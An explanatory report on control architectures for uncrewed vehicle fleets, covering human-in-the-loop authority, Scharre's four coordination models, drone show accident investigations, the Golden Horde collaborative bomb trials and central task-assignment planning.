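# Control architectures for multi-agent autonomous military systems

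## What a control architecture decides

A control architecture determines who or what makes each decision in a group of uncrewed vehicles or weapons, where the computing happens, and when. If each aircraft has its own remote pilot, there is little to settle because the pilot decides. When a force sends out ten or a hundred aircraft together, nobody can steer each one, so the architecture has to determine which aircraft searches which valley, what happens when two of them head for the same place, and who may order a shot. Staff can decide these things before launch, a computer at headquarters can decide them during the flight, or the vehicles can settle them by exchanging messages or just reacting to one another.

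A small search task helps distinguish these possibilities. Three vehicles, A, B and C, must search three areas, and each can cover one. The scores below represent how much useful searching each vehicle would do in each area, given its position, fuel and sensors.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Vehicle B | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Vehicle C | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The group's result is the sum of the scores for the areas it covers. An area covered twice counts once, at the higher score. A and B each score highest in area 1, so the group needs a way to decide which one covers it.

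### Command, control and autonomy

Armed forces distinguish between command and control. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, starts from definitions that NATO and the European Union share. Command is an individual's authority to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is the authority a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do, together with responsibility for carrying out orders. The study summarises command as the "what" and control as the "how". People settle most of the "what" before a group of vehicles takes off, when they set the objective, gather intelligence, study possible targets and choose the weapon and the conditions for its use. A control architecture governs what remains, which is the detailed and local direction of movement.

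In the search task, command includes ordering the search of these three areas, setting the time by which it must end, and making an officer responsible for it. Control is the work of assigning vehicles to areas. Armies that practise mission command, a doctrine in which commanders set a purpose and limits and subordinates choose the method, already divide work among people this way.

In 2016, the US project Perdix released 103 very small drones from the air. Planners wanted a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their paths in real time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to learn to think in terms of a "box", a volume of air within which the group could take any path.

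How much a machine can decide about how to carry out a task depends on what kind of machine it is. In *Beyond the buzzwords*, Joyce (2025) of the Australian Defence Force uses "automation" for a system that follows scripted rules of the form "if condition X holds, do Y". He reserves "autonomy" for a system that works out for itself how to reach a goal, and he thinks most of what flies today is highly automated, not autonomous. In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) make much the same distinction. They add a third category, the remotely operated vehicle, for which a person makes the decisions from a distance, and point out that one platform often mixes all three. A remotely piloted aircraft may fly its transit leg automatically.

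Official definitions of an autonomous weapon do not follow this engineering distinction. British doctrine, since withdrawn, reserved full autonomy for machines able to understand "higher-level intent". Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament criticised that bar as very high and possibly unattainable. The US Department of Defense instead defines autonomy by what the human operator does, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The two tests can classify the same weapon in opposite ways. A missile that compares radar signals with a stored list and dives on the first match follows a script in Joyce's sense, but it is still autonomous in the American sense if nobody selected that particular target.

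### Three questions that place a system

A control architecture determines when vehicles are assigned to areas. Staff can assign A, B and C before take-off and store the routes on board, which is called scripted control. A drone show is the simplest example. Alternatively, the assignment can wait until the vehicles are in the air and have information to report. Many systems combine the two, with behaviours written beforehand and selected during the flight.

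A control architecture decides where the computing happens. One computer, on the ground or in one of the aircraft, can collect all nine scores and send out three orders. Several computers can share the work, each controlling a few vehicles. Every vehicle can also run its own copy of the calculation, using whatever scores it has received. This choice determines how much data has to travel by radio and whether losing one machine would stop the rest.

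A control architecture decides who authorises the use of force, which is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system can act without approval while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the categories of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous, or in-the-loop, weapon engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An operator of a human-supervised, or on-the-loop, weapon can monitor an engagement and halt it. An "out of the loop" weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention after activation. A human in the loop does not have to steer the weapon, since the semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home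 in on a target that a person chose before launch.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Three vehicles might divide a search among themselves by radio and still need a person's approval for every shot, while a group that follows a script might fire without anyone approving the shot at that moment. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Joyce describes the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, new uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters, as "human-on-the-loop" systems, but adds that they cannot yet make lethal decisions independently. If so, they would be human-in-the-loop systems under the American definitions.

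### Scharre's four models

Much of the later writing on where the computing happens goes back to a short essay. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) set out four models, from the most centralised to the least. Under centralised control the vehicles send information to a central planner, which tasks each one individually, so A, B and C radio in their scores and wait for an area. Under hierarchical control a "squad" leader directs a few vehicles and takes its own orders from the level above. Three vehicles would form only one squad, so this model starts to matter at thirty. In coordination by consensus the vehicles exchange messages until they agree on a division of the areas, by voting or by an auction in which each one bids what an area is worth to it. In emergent coordination each vehicle follows a local rule, such as moving away from ground where it detects another vehicle searching,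 and the areas end up divided as a by-product, without negotiation.

In Scharre's account, the choice of architecture depends mostly on bandwidth. Central or hierarchical planning may reach a good or "good enough" answer sooner, but every report has to travel to the centre and every instruction back out. Voting and auctions can still work when the vehicles have little bandwidth between them. Emergent coordination is possible even when they cannot communicate directly, because a vehicle can watch its neighbours, as flocking birds do, or respond to changes that others have made in the surroundings, as termites do when they build. A group that coordinates this way without radio links has none for an enemy to jam. However, emergent coordination can take longer, as with ant colonies, which find the shortest route to food only after many repetitions. A commander also cannot predict what a given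 member of a fully decentralised group will do.

Scharre sees a case for decentralised control even when communications are good, because detailed plans are brittle when the situation changes fast and decisions made close to the event come sooner. Here he counts local squad leaders among the decentralised options, although he grouped hierarchy with central planning when he discussed bandwidth. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) uses the same four models and classes hierarchy as "centralised". The disagreement is harmless as long as readers remember that a hierarchy can be nearly as rigid as a single planner or nearly as loose as a flock, depending on how much the squad leaders may decide alone.

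Besides connectivity, Scharre names six things that should weigh in the choice:

- how capable each vehicle is, relative to the difficulty of the task;
- how much people know about the task and the surroundings beforehand;
- how far the surroundings, or the mission itself, change on the way;
- how fast the group must react;
- how much the task requires the vehicles to cooperate at all;
- how likely a poor solution is, and how bad its consequences would be.

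The last item can outweigh the rest. For example, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that speed and the ability to absorb losses may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, while a commander attacking soft targets may care more about knowing what the group will do.

Scharre reasoned his way to these conditions from principle, from animals and from a few early experiments, and measured none of the trade-offs. When he wrote, researchers at Harvard had made a thousand simple robots form shapes, and the Naval Postgraduate School was still working towards a mock dogfight of fifty drones against fifty. He thought the best group would change models as conditions changed, using bandwidth when it was available and falling back on local decisions when it was not. He also thought different levels could use different models, with emergent coordination between neighbouring vehicles, a central planner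 for the groups, and people deciding strategy.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate command from coordination, which Scharre's scale combines. In their account, an architecture determines how orders reach the vehicles: through one controller, through several leaders, by broadcast to the whole group, or as a call to run one of a stored set of behaviours. Auctions and flocking rules are methods of coordination that could in theory be used with any of these. For example, one group might share data by consensus and follow a leader for its route. This describes real software more accurately than Scharre's scale but is less convenient to use. Scharre's scale also excludes fleets that fly a stored script, because all four of its models have the group coordinating during the mission. A fleet's place on the scale doesn't determine who approves a strike, which Scharre treats as a separate job that one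 of several human controllers could hold.

### Why the largest fleets have a centre

Researchers who take their ideas from bees and starlings have tended to expect decentralised control to prevail. Vásárhelyi, a physicist at Eötvös University in Budapest, was one of them but has changed his mind. His team flew flocks of 50 to 100 real quadcopters without a central controller and simulated up to 5,000. In *Drone swarms* (2026), he writes that the team "blindly believed" decentralisation was the inevitable future. They founded a company on that belief in 2015, but it found few customers for large decentralised fleets. Customers wanted drone shows instead, and the company ended up developing software that flies some of the largest fleets in the world under central control. He now argues that the largest real swarms, in both shows and military operations, have a centre.

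| | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, in space and time | Lower; behaviour can be non-deterministic |
| Optimisation | Over the whole fleet | Local |
| What limits size | Computing and radio load at the centre | Complex interactions among the drones |
| Effect of failures | Single drones matter little, the centre is critical | Gradual degradation |
| Response to local change | Slower, since the centre must replan | Fast |
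| Cost per drone | Lower | Higher, with more computing and sensing on board |
| Testing and certification | Easier | Difficult |

Most of the reasons behind this comparison are practical. A drone that only follows instructions does not need to communicate with its neighbours or assess a situation, so it can be simple and cheap, and the saving multiplies with the size of the fleet. A decentralised drone must keep itself safe even when something has gone wrong, which takes complicated fail-safe logic. Vásárhelyi says human pilots underestimate how much of this they do by eye. Drones in such fleets often broadcast messages without acknowledgement, so each must infer whether the others received them. He found that scaling up was one of the hardest problems in decentralisation, although textbooks list it as an advantage, because many local interactions can add up to chaotic motion that nobody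 designed. Central systems already handle several thousand drones. The operator of a decentralised fleet specifies what to do but not how, and few operators want to give up control over the "how".

This may not carry over to war, because drone shows face no jamming and an enemy would first attack the stable ground link that shows depend on. Vásárhelyi gives no example to support the military half of his claim, and he runs a company that sells central control. His definition of central control also covers both a ground station that plans the flight beforehand and one that adapts the plan while the drones are in the air. A precisely choreographed show relies on the advance planning, so its success is better evidence for scripted flight than for a planner that reassigns tasks in mid-flight. He ultimately recommends a hybrid, with local decisions only where they clearly help, as in last-moment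 collision avoidance or tasks that need adaptive cooperation, and as much deterministic central control as possible everywhere else.

### The dispute over the word "swarm"

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, define a swarm as a distributed system whose members synchronize a shared picture of the situation and jointly decide what to do next, without a central controller or designated leader. By this definition, the centrally controlled fleets that Vásárhelyi calls swarms do not qualify. One person operating a hundred drones is "not swarming", they write, and neither is a light show or a team that follows a leader. They say they interviewed at least a hundred experts and found no evidence of a real swarm anywhere.

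They illustrate the difference with an imagined battle between two forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, one operator runs pre-scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy and avoids collisions. On the Red side, the drones assess the situation together and divide the targets one to one, which saves ammunition. (The search task penalises the same kind of waste, because a second visit to an area adds nothing.) When jamming cuts Red's links to headquarters, the drones still share a common picture through short-range links. Blue cannot adapt as a group, and its controller is a single point of failure.

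Bates and Quick both have a commercial interest in the subject. Bates heads Cachai, a start-up that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, and Quick founded a professional services firm and has long worked on distributed systems for clients. They advise the Pentagon to require consensus-based software in its tenders, and a buyer who accepted their definition would look for the kind of product Cachai offers. The technical distinction is still valid, and it fits Vásárhelyi's experience, since Bates and Quick concede that centralised systems scale more easily but object that they are also easier to defeat. However, their definition is less clear-cut than it looks. They compare the ideal swarm to an ant colony, but ants keep no synchronised common picture, and Scharre's emergent model, in which vehicles merely react to their neighbours, seems not to meet the definition.

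Other sources are no more consistent about what counts as a swarm. According to Verbruggen, many swarm roboticists regard a centrally controlled group as an ordinary multi-robot system, while policy writers call it a swarm too. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no agreed definition, and their experts' minimum size for a swarm ranged from two vehicles to forty. Annett and colleagues, at the US National Defense University, list swarming drones among "current operational realities" only seven months after Bates and Quick denied that any existed. Annett and colleagues do not say which architecture they mean, so the two statements may not conflict. The broad sense is more useful here, so a swarm means a group of vehicles commanded as one unit, whether or not it is centrally controlled.

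"Collaborative" needs the same caution, because a programme with that word in its title may be scripted or hierarchical. Golden Horde, a US Air Force project for collaborative weapons, let the weapons choose only among plays that people had approved before launch. In CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, the vehicles recommended actions to a human supervisor, who could approve or reject them. The press and campaigners often called CODE a swarm, but its manager told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that it was not one. Annett and colleagues want official documents to drop such labels and state which subsystems are automatic, which a person controls remotely, and which make their own decisions. They worry that a commander who hears that a system is autonomous, when it actually depends on a radio link to a human operator, will expect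 too much of it once jamming starts.

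## Behaviour fixed before launch: scripts and playbooks

Scripted control fixes the entire division of work before take-off. Civilian drone shows use scripted control. Several have gone wrong in public, so accident investigators have described in some detail how these shows work.

### How a drone show is scripted

One of the fullest descriptions of a scripted drone fleet is *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), an Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) accident report on a show in Melbourne in July 2023. (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft.) The fleet consisted of 500 quadcopters, each 36 cm square. Designers drew the show in one program, which produced a file with a flight path for every drone. Each path was a list of timed waypoints and changes of light colour. At the site, the crew imported the file into a second program on a laptop,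 which uploaded each drone's path over Wi-Fi. The pilot then gave a single launch command, and after a ten-second countdown each drone flew its own path independently of the others.

The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so their separation depended on the paths. If *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the planned position of drone *i* at time *t*, the designers need

|*p*ᵢ(*t*) − *p*ⱼ(*t*)| ≥ *d*

for every pair of drones at every moment, where *d* is the smallest distance they will accept. A fleet of 500 has 124,750 pairs, which a computer on the ground can check before anyone drives to the site. In Melbourne, *d* was about 1.5 m.

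This check only covers planned positions. It holds in flight if each drone is where its file puts it at the right second, so the fleet needs a common clock and very accurate positions. Uncorrected satellite navigation can be several metres out. The Melbourne crew therefore set up a stationary receiver near the launch site, whose corrections cut the error to centimetres. Even so, two of these drones flying 1.5 m apart could touch before the laptop showed its "too far" message. They would touch once each had drifted about 57 cm towards the other, and the message appeared only when a drone was more than 80 cm from its planned position.

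Failsafes deal with drones that depart from the script. The pilot can order a drone to hold its position, return to the launch site or land where it is. A drone also turns back automatically when its battery runs low or when it crosses the geofence, a boundary of coordinates around the show that the crew uploads beforehand. If it stays outside the geofence, its motors stop and it falls, so the crew keeps people out of a zone around the show. These measures are suited to failures of one or a few drones. According to the ATSB, ordering the whole fleet home at once would probably cause many collisions because the drones cannot detect one another on the way back.

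### When the loaded data are wrong

Adding the same offset to every path doesn't change the distances between the drones, so a crew can move a whole show sideways or upwards to clear an obstacle, as the Melbourne pilot did to avoid a boat's mast. An error that all the drones share likewise doesn't by itself make them collide, although it may carry them over the crowd. They can collide if the error differs between drones, or if the starting grid in the software doesn't match the drones on the ground.

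A drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 had both kinds of error. The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones on a small peninsula. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives the order of events. Shortly before the show, about five drones were not accepting launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. At lift-off the drones rose in uneven layers. As they moved towards their first picture, they changed position and height, and some collided and fell. One flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. The crew then found that they had never sent the file with the final flight paths and that the centre of the show was misaligned.

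The board published its final report in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news account of the report, traces the collisions to a centre point set about 5 m from the intended one. As a result, the software assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment moved the show some 18 m closer to the spectators. (A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 m from the pivot by about 12 m, and points farther out by more.) When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. WDBO does not say whether the other two were the ones the crew had removed. If they were, the missed update did no harm.

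The pilot's laptop still had the geofence buffer set to 5 m, although Sky Elements had reduced it to 1 m twelve days earlier. The larger buffer let a stray drone travel further before the failsafe acted, and the rotation had already brought the boundary closer to the audience. Cutting the motors does little to stop a drone that is already moving fast. The drone that hit the boy reached 66 mph before it crossed the geofence and was still travelling at about 45 mph at the end, according to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

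The pilot lost control of 43 drones and let the rest carry on. He told investigators that continuing was safest for the audience, given the steps needed to pause the show and bring the drones back. The remaining drones finished without incident. His choice follows from the architecture, because the ground software had checked the show's paths for conflicts but nobody had checked a set of paths for abandoning it halfway.

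The board named the pilot's failure to centre the show over the physical launch site as the probable cause. It also found that the company had no formal procedure for a second person to verify the critical settings. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists a licence suspension for safety violations at the show. FOX 35 reports that Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent verification and locked flight settings. Nearly all of this work happens before launch, which makes sense because the fleet's decisions are also made then.

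The Melbourne show failed because of a wrong assumption about the weather. The drones could hold position in winds up to 8 m/s (15.6 knots). The crew measured up to 14 knots at ground level but took no reading at the height of the show, where the wind was more than twice the limit. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were out of position. The fleet still set off for the show area on schedule because the script contained no condition to stop it. The laptop was displaying a wind estimate calculated from the drones' tilt and motor speed, but the pilots didn't know about the display and the software gave no alarm. The pilot's first order to hold position failed because he had not selected any drones to receive it. A second order reached the drones, but by then collisions and autopilot failures were spreading, and 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour.

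Worn parts and changes in radio conditions can also make drones depart from their planned flight. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) describes a British case from March 2025 in which vibration, possibly from a worn motor, corrupted the height estimate of one of 540 drones. The drone's software calculated that it was descending and added thrust, so it climbed out of formation to 196 m. The geofence failsafe then cut its motors as designed, and it landed 50 m outside the zone the crew had kept clear. *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) recounts that 89 drones went into failsafe at the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026 after what the operators called an unforeseen change in the radio environment.

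A scripted fleet carries out whatever somebody loaded, so a wrong number affects the flight unless a person catches it first, as these accidents illustrate. They are not evidence that scripting is unreliable in general, because investigators write about the shows that fail. The pilot in Orlando had flown roughly 300 shows.

### From a script to a playbook

After the Melbourne accident, the operator added several go/no-go points to its launch sequence, where the crew must decide whether to continue. This makes the script conditional, so the launch continues only if the wind is acceptable. A playbook extends this use of conditions. Before launch, people write a set of group behaviours, called plays, and attach a condition to each. During the mission, software checks the conditions and starts the play that applies.

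A play has a trigger condition, a set of roles for the vehicles, and limits on where it may be used and against what. Suppose vehicles A, B and C are looking for a missing hiker and carry three plays.

| Play | Trigger | Roles | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No other trigger applies | Each vehicle covers its own area | Stay inside the three areas |
| Confirm | A camera detects a possible person | The finder circles the spot, the nearest other vehicle photographs it from another side, the third keeps searching | Stay above 40 m; stop after five minutes |
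| Go home | Battery below 25% | The vehicle concerned returns | Use the agreed corridor |

Programmers can encode this as a finite-state machine. Each vehicle is always in exactly one state, such as "searching" or "going home", and a rule for each permitted change of state gives the condition that triggers it. Three states need at most six rules, but ten could need ninety, and anyone who adds an eleventh has to consider how it connects to all the others.

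A behaviour tree is often easier to extend. The software runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". One kind of node, a selector, tries its branches in order until it finds one that does not fail. Another, a sequence, carries out its steps in order and gives up at the first that fails. The tree for each vehicle could be a selector with three branches:

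1. If the battery is below 25%, fly home.
2. If a camera in the group has detected a possible person, take a role in Confirm.
3. Otherwise, search.

Suppose A has 40% of its battery left when it detects something. The first branch requires a battery below 25%, so it fails and the software moves to the second. A then circles and broadcasts the coordinates. B is closer than C, so B takes the second role. Once A's battery falls below 25%, the first branch succeeds on the next pass, and A leaves for home even if it is halfway round a circle. A reviewer can read the priorities from top to bottom, and a developer can add a new play at one place in the list.

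The group can select a play but cannot invent one. It fills in the details, such as the coordinates, the vehicle for each role and the exact path, so nobody knows beforehand precisely where each vehicle will fly. Staff approve a rule that can produce many different flights, whereas in a drone show they approve the exact flight. Using a playbook still counts as automation by Joyce's definitions.

The example also has no rule for passing the role of finder to B when A goes home during Confirm. B takes its photographs and returns to searching once the play ends, leaving no vehicle to watch the hiker. The staff could add a play for handing over, but they would then have to decide what happens when A and B each detect someone at the same moment, since the vehicle that A needs as a helper is already a finder. A playbook with ten plays has 45 pairs whose triggers might hold at the same time, and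 ranking the plays by priority doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviour makes sense.

Play-calling comes from research on how people work with automation, and Miller and Parasuraman set out the idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They observed that people delegate to one another much more flexibly than they do to machines. A coach can name a play and leave the rest to the team, or add detailed instructions for one player. To allow the same with uncrewed aircraft, they proposed that the supervisor and the software share a model that breaks tasks into progressively smaller steps, so that the supervisor could give orders at whatever level of detail suited the situation. They described a mission-planning prototype called Playbook. In their design, a person calls the play and the software works out how to carry it out. A weapon that checks its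 own triggers in flight also calls the play itself, so people hand over more decisions to it than the shared terminology suggests.

### Golden Horde, 2019–2021

The US Air Force tried this approach in Golden Horde, which it selected in 2019 as one of its Vanguard programmes. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) led the work. Engineers equipped the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb already in service, with a radio for communicating with other bombs, a seeker that could home in on GPS jammers, and a processor loaded with a playbook of collaborative algorithms.

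The first flight took place on 15 December 2020, when an F-16 released two of the modified bombs. AFRL reported that they established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The software checked the jammer against rules of engagement loaded by a mission planner and ranked it below other targets. The bombs then jointly identified the two highest-priority targets. However, the wrong software had been loaded on the weapons, so commands from the collaborative processor never reached the navigation system, and both bombs flew to a fail-safe location. Scott's *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* places the fault in the link between the two weapons, but AFRL ran the test, and its more specific account places the fault inside each bomb, between the processor and the navigation system.

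AFRL called the flight a success. That is generous, since neither bomb hit its intended target, but the new parts mostly worked. The fault was closer to the one in Orlando than to anything peculiar to collaborating weapons. In both cases, people had prepared suitable instructions and then sent up vehicles that did not carry them correctly. This time, though, the planners had chosen a place for the bombs to go if no new target arrived.

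Four bombs flew on 19 February 2021, after the team had corrected the software and checked it in simulations connected to the real hardware. According to AFRL (2021), the bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and hit them at coordinated times, all without human intervention. For the last flight, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A ground station joined the radio network and sent the group a new high-priority target. Two bombs made a synchronised attack on a single location, and two others made an attack, also synchronised, on separate targets. AFRL (2021) reported that the timing algorithm handled the attack on a single location without any change to the software.

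The programme dropped twelve bombs in three flights, enough to show that weapons can exchange data, pick from a list and coordinate their arrival in the short time a gliding bomb has. The flights provide little evidence of how reliably they would do so. AFRL's announcements, which report on the laboratory's own programme, include no miss distances and no comparison with the same bombs flown at fixed coordinates. They also don't describe a target that the planners had failed to anticipate, where a playbook would be weakest. Although the target that "popped up" in February was new to the bombs, they already carried the rules for dealing with it.

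AFRL called the weapons semi-autonomous because they followed predefined rules of engagement and executed only plays from an approved list. The American legal category depends on who selected the targets, not on what people had approved beforehand, so a weapon could meet one test without meeting the other.

When AFRL announced the first flight, it said that it had no intention of moving the technology to the operational Small Diameter Bomb. It presented the flights as groundwork for other weapons, which it did not name. By March 2021 it had also cancelled two further demonstrations, one with collaborative decoys and one with decoys and bombs together. The money and attention went to the Colosseum, a simulation environment in which digital copies of weapons can fight alongside real ones, with small drones standing in for weapons in some tests. The May flight completed the bomb project. In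 2026 Golden Horde is best read as a finished experiment rather than a weapon in service, and its flights are evidence of what was feasible in 2020 and 2021.

### What advance approval covers

The main advantage of a playbook is that people can examine every play before launch. A commander can remove plays that do not suit the mission, and a legal adviser can ask what conditions would trigger a particular attack. Vehicles also need little bandwidth to coordinate, because a short message can name a play that they all already carry. A playbook may be flexible enough for a mission that planners understand well, such as an attack on known types of air defence in a defined area.

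Scott writes that the Golden Horde system "cannot violate defined Rules of Engagement". This is true of the selection logic if the programmers wrote it correctly, but not of the weapon as a whole, because people approve the response to a condition and the weapon relies on its sensors to detect that condition. A play approved for use against radars will also run, exactly as approved, against a civilian transmitter that the seeker mistakes for a radar. An enemy who learns the triggers could exploit this, for instance by using cheap transmitters to set off a play that wastes weapons. What the vehicles carry can also differ from what people approved, as it did in both the first Golden Horde flight and the Orlando show.

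The main weakness is that the group has no good response to a situation nobody wrote a play for. The software will still do something, so its default behaviour deserves more scrutiny than any single play. The scripted fleet in Melbourne continued by default, which made matters worse. Golden Horde's default was a fixed aim point, which is sensible on a test range cleared of people. In a war, a point that was empty when planners chose it could be occupied an hour later, and the bomb would have no play for detecting the change.

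Writing more plays closes some of these gaps, but it also gives reviewers more combinations to check, and tests can cover only some of them. Reviewing everything beforehand therefore becomes less of an advantage as the playbook grows. It helps most when the playbook is short and conditions are familiar, but a simple script might do almost as well in those cases.

Golden Horde's last flight suggested another way to handle the unexpected. By sending a new target from the ground station, someone outside the group could change its priorities after launch without writing a new play. The bombs still divided the work and timed the attack themselves. This only helps if the person on the ground has information the weapons lack and a working radio link.

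## A central planner that assigns tasks during the mission

A central planner does what the ground station did in Golden Horde's last flight, but it also divides the work among the vehicles and updates their assignments throughout the mission as they report. Because the planner recalculates the assignments when conditions change, nobody has to write a play for each situation beforehand. However, the whole group depends on one computer and the radio links to it.

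### The planning cycle

For the search by vehicles A, B and C, one round of planning goes like this:

1. Each vehicle reports its position, its remaining fuel, the state of its sensors and anything it has found.
2. The planner merges the reports into one picture.
3. It scores every vehicle for every area and looks for the division with the highest total.
4. It sends each vehicle its task.
5. It compares later reports with the progress it expected, and calculates again when the two differ or something new turns up.

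Merging reports is hard because the planner has to determine whether they describe the same person. If A and B each report a person, at points 30 m apart, there could be one hiker or two. Counting one person as two wastes a vehicle, while counting two as one may leave somebody on the hillside. Later steps work from the merged picture, so they will not detect the mistake.

Mathematicians call the third step the assignment problem. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of vehicle *i* in area *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the planner sends vehicle *i* to area *j* and 0 if it does not. The planner chooses the values of *x* that maximise

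Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

while giving each vehicle one area and each area one vehicle. Three vehicles and three areas allow six divisions.

| Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (9) | A (6) | C (5) | 20 |
| A (10) | B (2) | C (5) | 17 |
| A (10) | C (2) | B (3) | 15 |
| B (9) | C (2) | A (2) | 13 |
| C (3) | A (6) | B (3) | 12 |
| C (3) | B (2) | A (2) | 7 |

The best division sends A to area 2, B to area 1 and C to area 3, for a total of 20. A scores highest in area 1, and higher there than B, but it is the only vehicle that scores well in area 2. Moving A from area 1 to area 2 loses 4 points, while moving B from area 2 to area 1 gains 7. If each vehicle went where it scored highest, A and B would both search area 1, no vehicle would search area 2, and the total would be 15.

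Now suppose smoke drifts over area 1 during the search. B has only a daylight camera, so its score there falls from 9 to 4. A has a thermal camera and would still score 10 there. The current division is now worth 15, and swapping A and B would raise it to 17. Neither vehicle searches while they change places, though, so the swap is worthwhile only if the flying time loses less than 2 points. A planner that ignores this loss may send vehicles back and forth whenever the scores change slightly. Designers can prevent that by subtracting a penalty for every change of task, but a high penalty makes the group slow to respond.

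### Which problems a planner can solve exactly

The number of possible divisions grows so fast that twenty vehicles and twenty areas allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, far too many to list. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best division without listing them all. Subtracting the same amount from all of one vehicle's scores lowers every possible total equally, so the best division stays the same. This is also true of subtracting the same amount from all the scores for one area. The method repeats these adjustments until the table is simple enough to show the best division. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of vehicles, so a fleet ten times as large takes about a thousand times as many steps. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles takes something like a billion steps, or around a second on one ordinary processor.

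This only works if the value of sending a vehicle to a task does not depend on where the others go. Weapons break that condition. A weapon with a 70% chance of destroying a target is worth a lot if it is the only one sent. If another such weapon is already on its way, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 70% to 91%, and the second weapon has added only 21 points. With *V*ⱼ as the value of target *j* and *p*ᵢⱼ as the chance that weapon *i* destroys it, the planner now has to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive:

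Σⱼ *V*ⱼ Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

In the weapon-target assignment problem, several weapons may go to the same target. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that this problem is NP-complete. No known method always finds the best allocation without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If all the weapons are equally effective against any given target, the planner can find the best allocation by assigning each weapon in turn wherever it adds the most value. With a mixed arsenal, it usually has to accept a good allocation that may not be the best.

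Planning searches becomes hard once each vehicle has to visit several areas, because the order of the visits changes the distance flown. Tasks that need two different vehicles at the same moment are also hard to plan. A central planner has all the data in one place, so it can look for the best plan for the whole fleet, but these difficulties mean it isn't guaranteed to find one.

### Message load and delay

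A central planner for *n* vehicles receives *n* reports and sends up to *n* orders in every round. The table of scores grows faster, to a million entries for 1,000 vehicles and 1,000 areas, so it makes sense for vehicles to report their state and let the planner calculate the scores. Vehicles that share a radio channel still have to take turns. If each report occupied the channel for 1 ms, one round of reports would take 49 ms for 49 vehicles and one second for 1,000.

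Real systems can do better than that by sending less data. Crazyswarm, a research system that the University of Southern California published in 2017, flew 49 palm-sized quadcopters on one radio system with a delay of about 26 ms by compressing the data and sending it one way. That delay covers the delivery of position data indoors, since the quadcopters did most of their own calculations. A planner that waits for reports and works out new tasks would need longer. Limited power also restricts how much of a planner's work such small machines can take over. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reports that all the electronics on a drone under 50 g share about 100 to 200 milliwatts.

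Hu, Bruno and colleagues (2018), in *To Centralize or Not To Centralize*, measured the delay that task assignment itself adds. They flew 12 drones connected to a cluster of ten servers, then simulated fleets of up to 20,000. Simulated scheduling delays were within 2% of those measured on the real drones. Their central scheduler took tasks in the order they arrived, ruled out drones without the right sensors, and chose the drone whose battery the task would drain least. For comparison, they had each drone pick the first suitable task from a shared list, using only information about its own position, equipment and battery.

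With 12 drones, both methods assigned a task within a few milliseconds. With 1,000 simulated drones, the self-selecting fleet was about as fast as before, but the central scheduler sometimes took more than 100 ms. At 10,000 drones and above, most tasks suffered long delays (the chart's axis runs to 600 ms). Messages between the servers and the drones took up 34% of the time on average, and the scheduler spent the rest polling the fleet and choosing drones. The delay fell when Hu and colleagues simulated a faster network and several schedulers working in parallel, so better engineering could avoid some of the growth. The times are eight years old, but each added vehicle still gives a single scheduler more work.

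Whether the delays at large scale are "prohibitively high", as Hu and colleagues call them, depends on the task. Half a second hardly matters to a vehicle about to search an area for twenty minutes, but two aircraft on a collision course at 30 m/s each travel 15 m in that time. This is a good reason for a central planner to assign tasks and leave last-moment avoidance to the vehicles, as in the hybrid that Vásárhelyi recommends.

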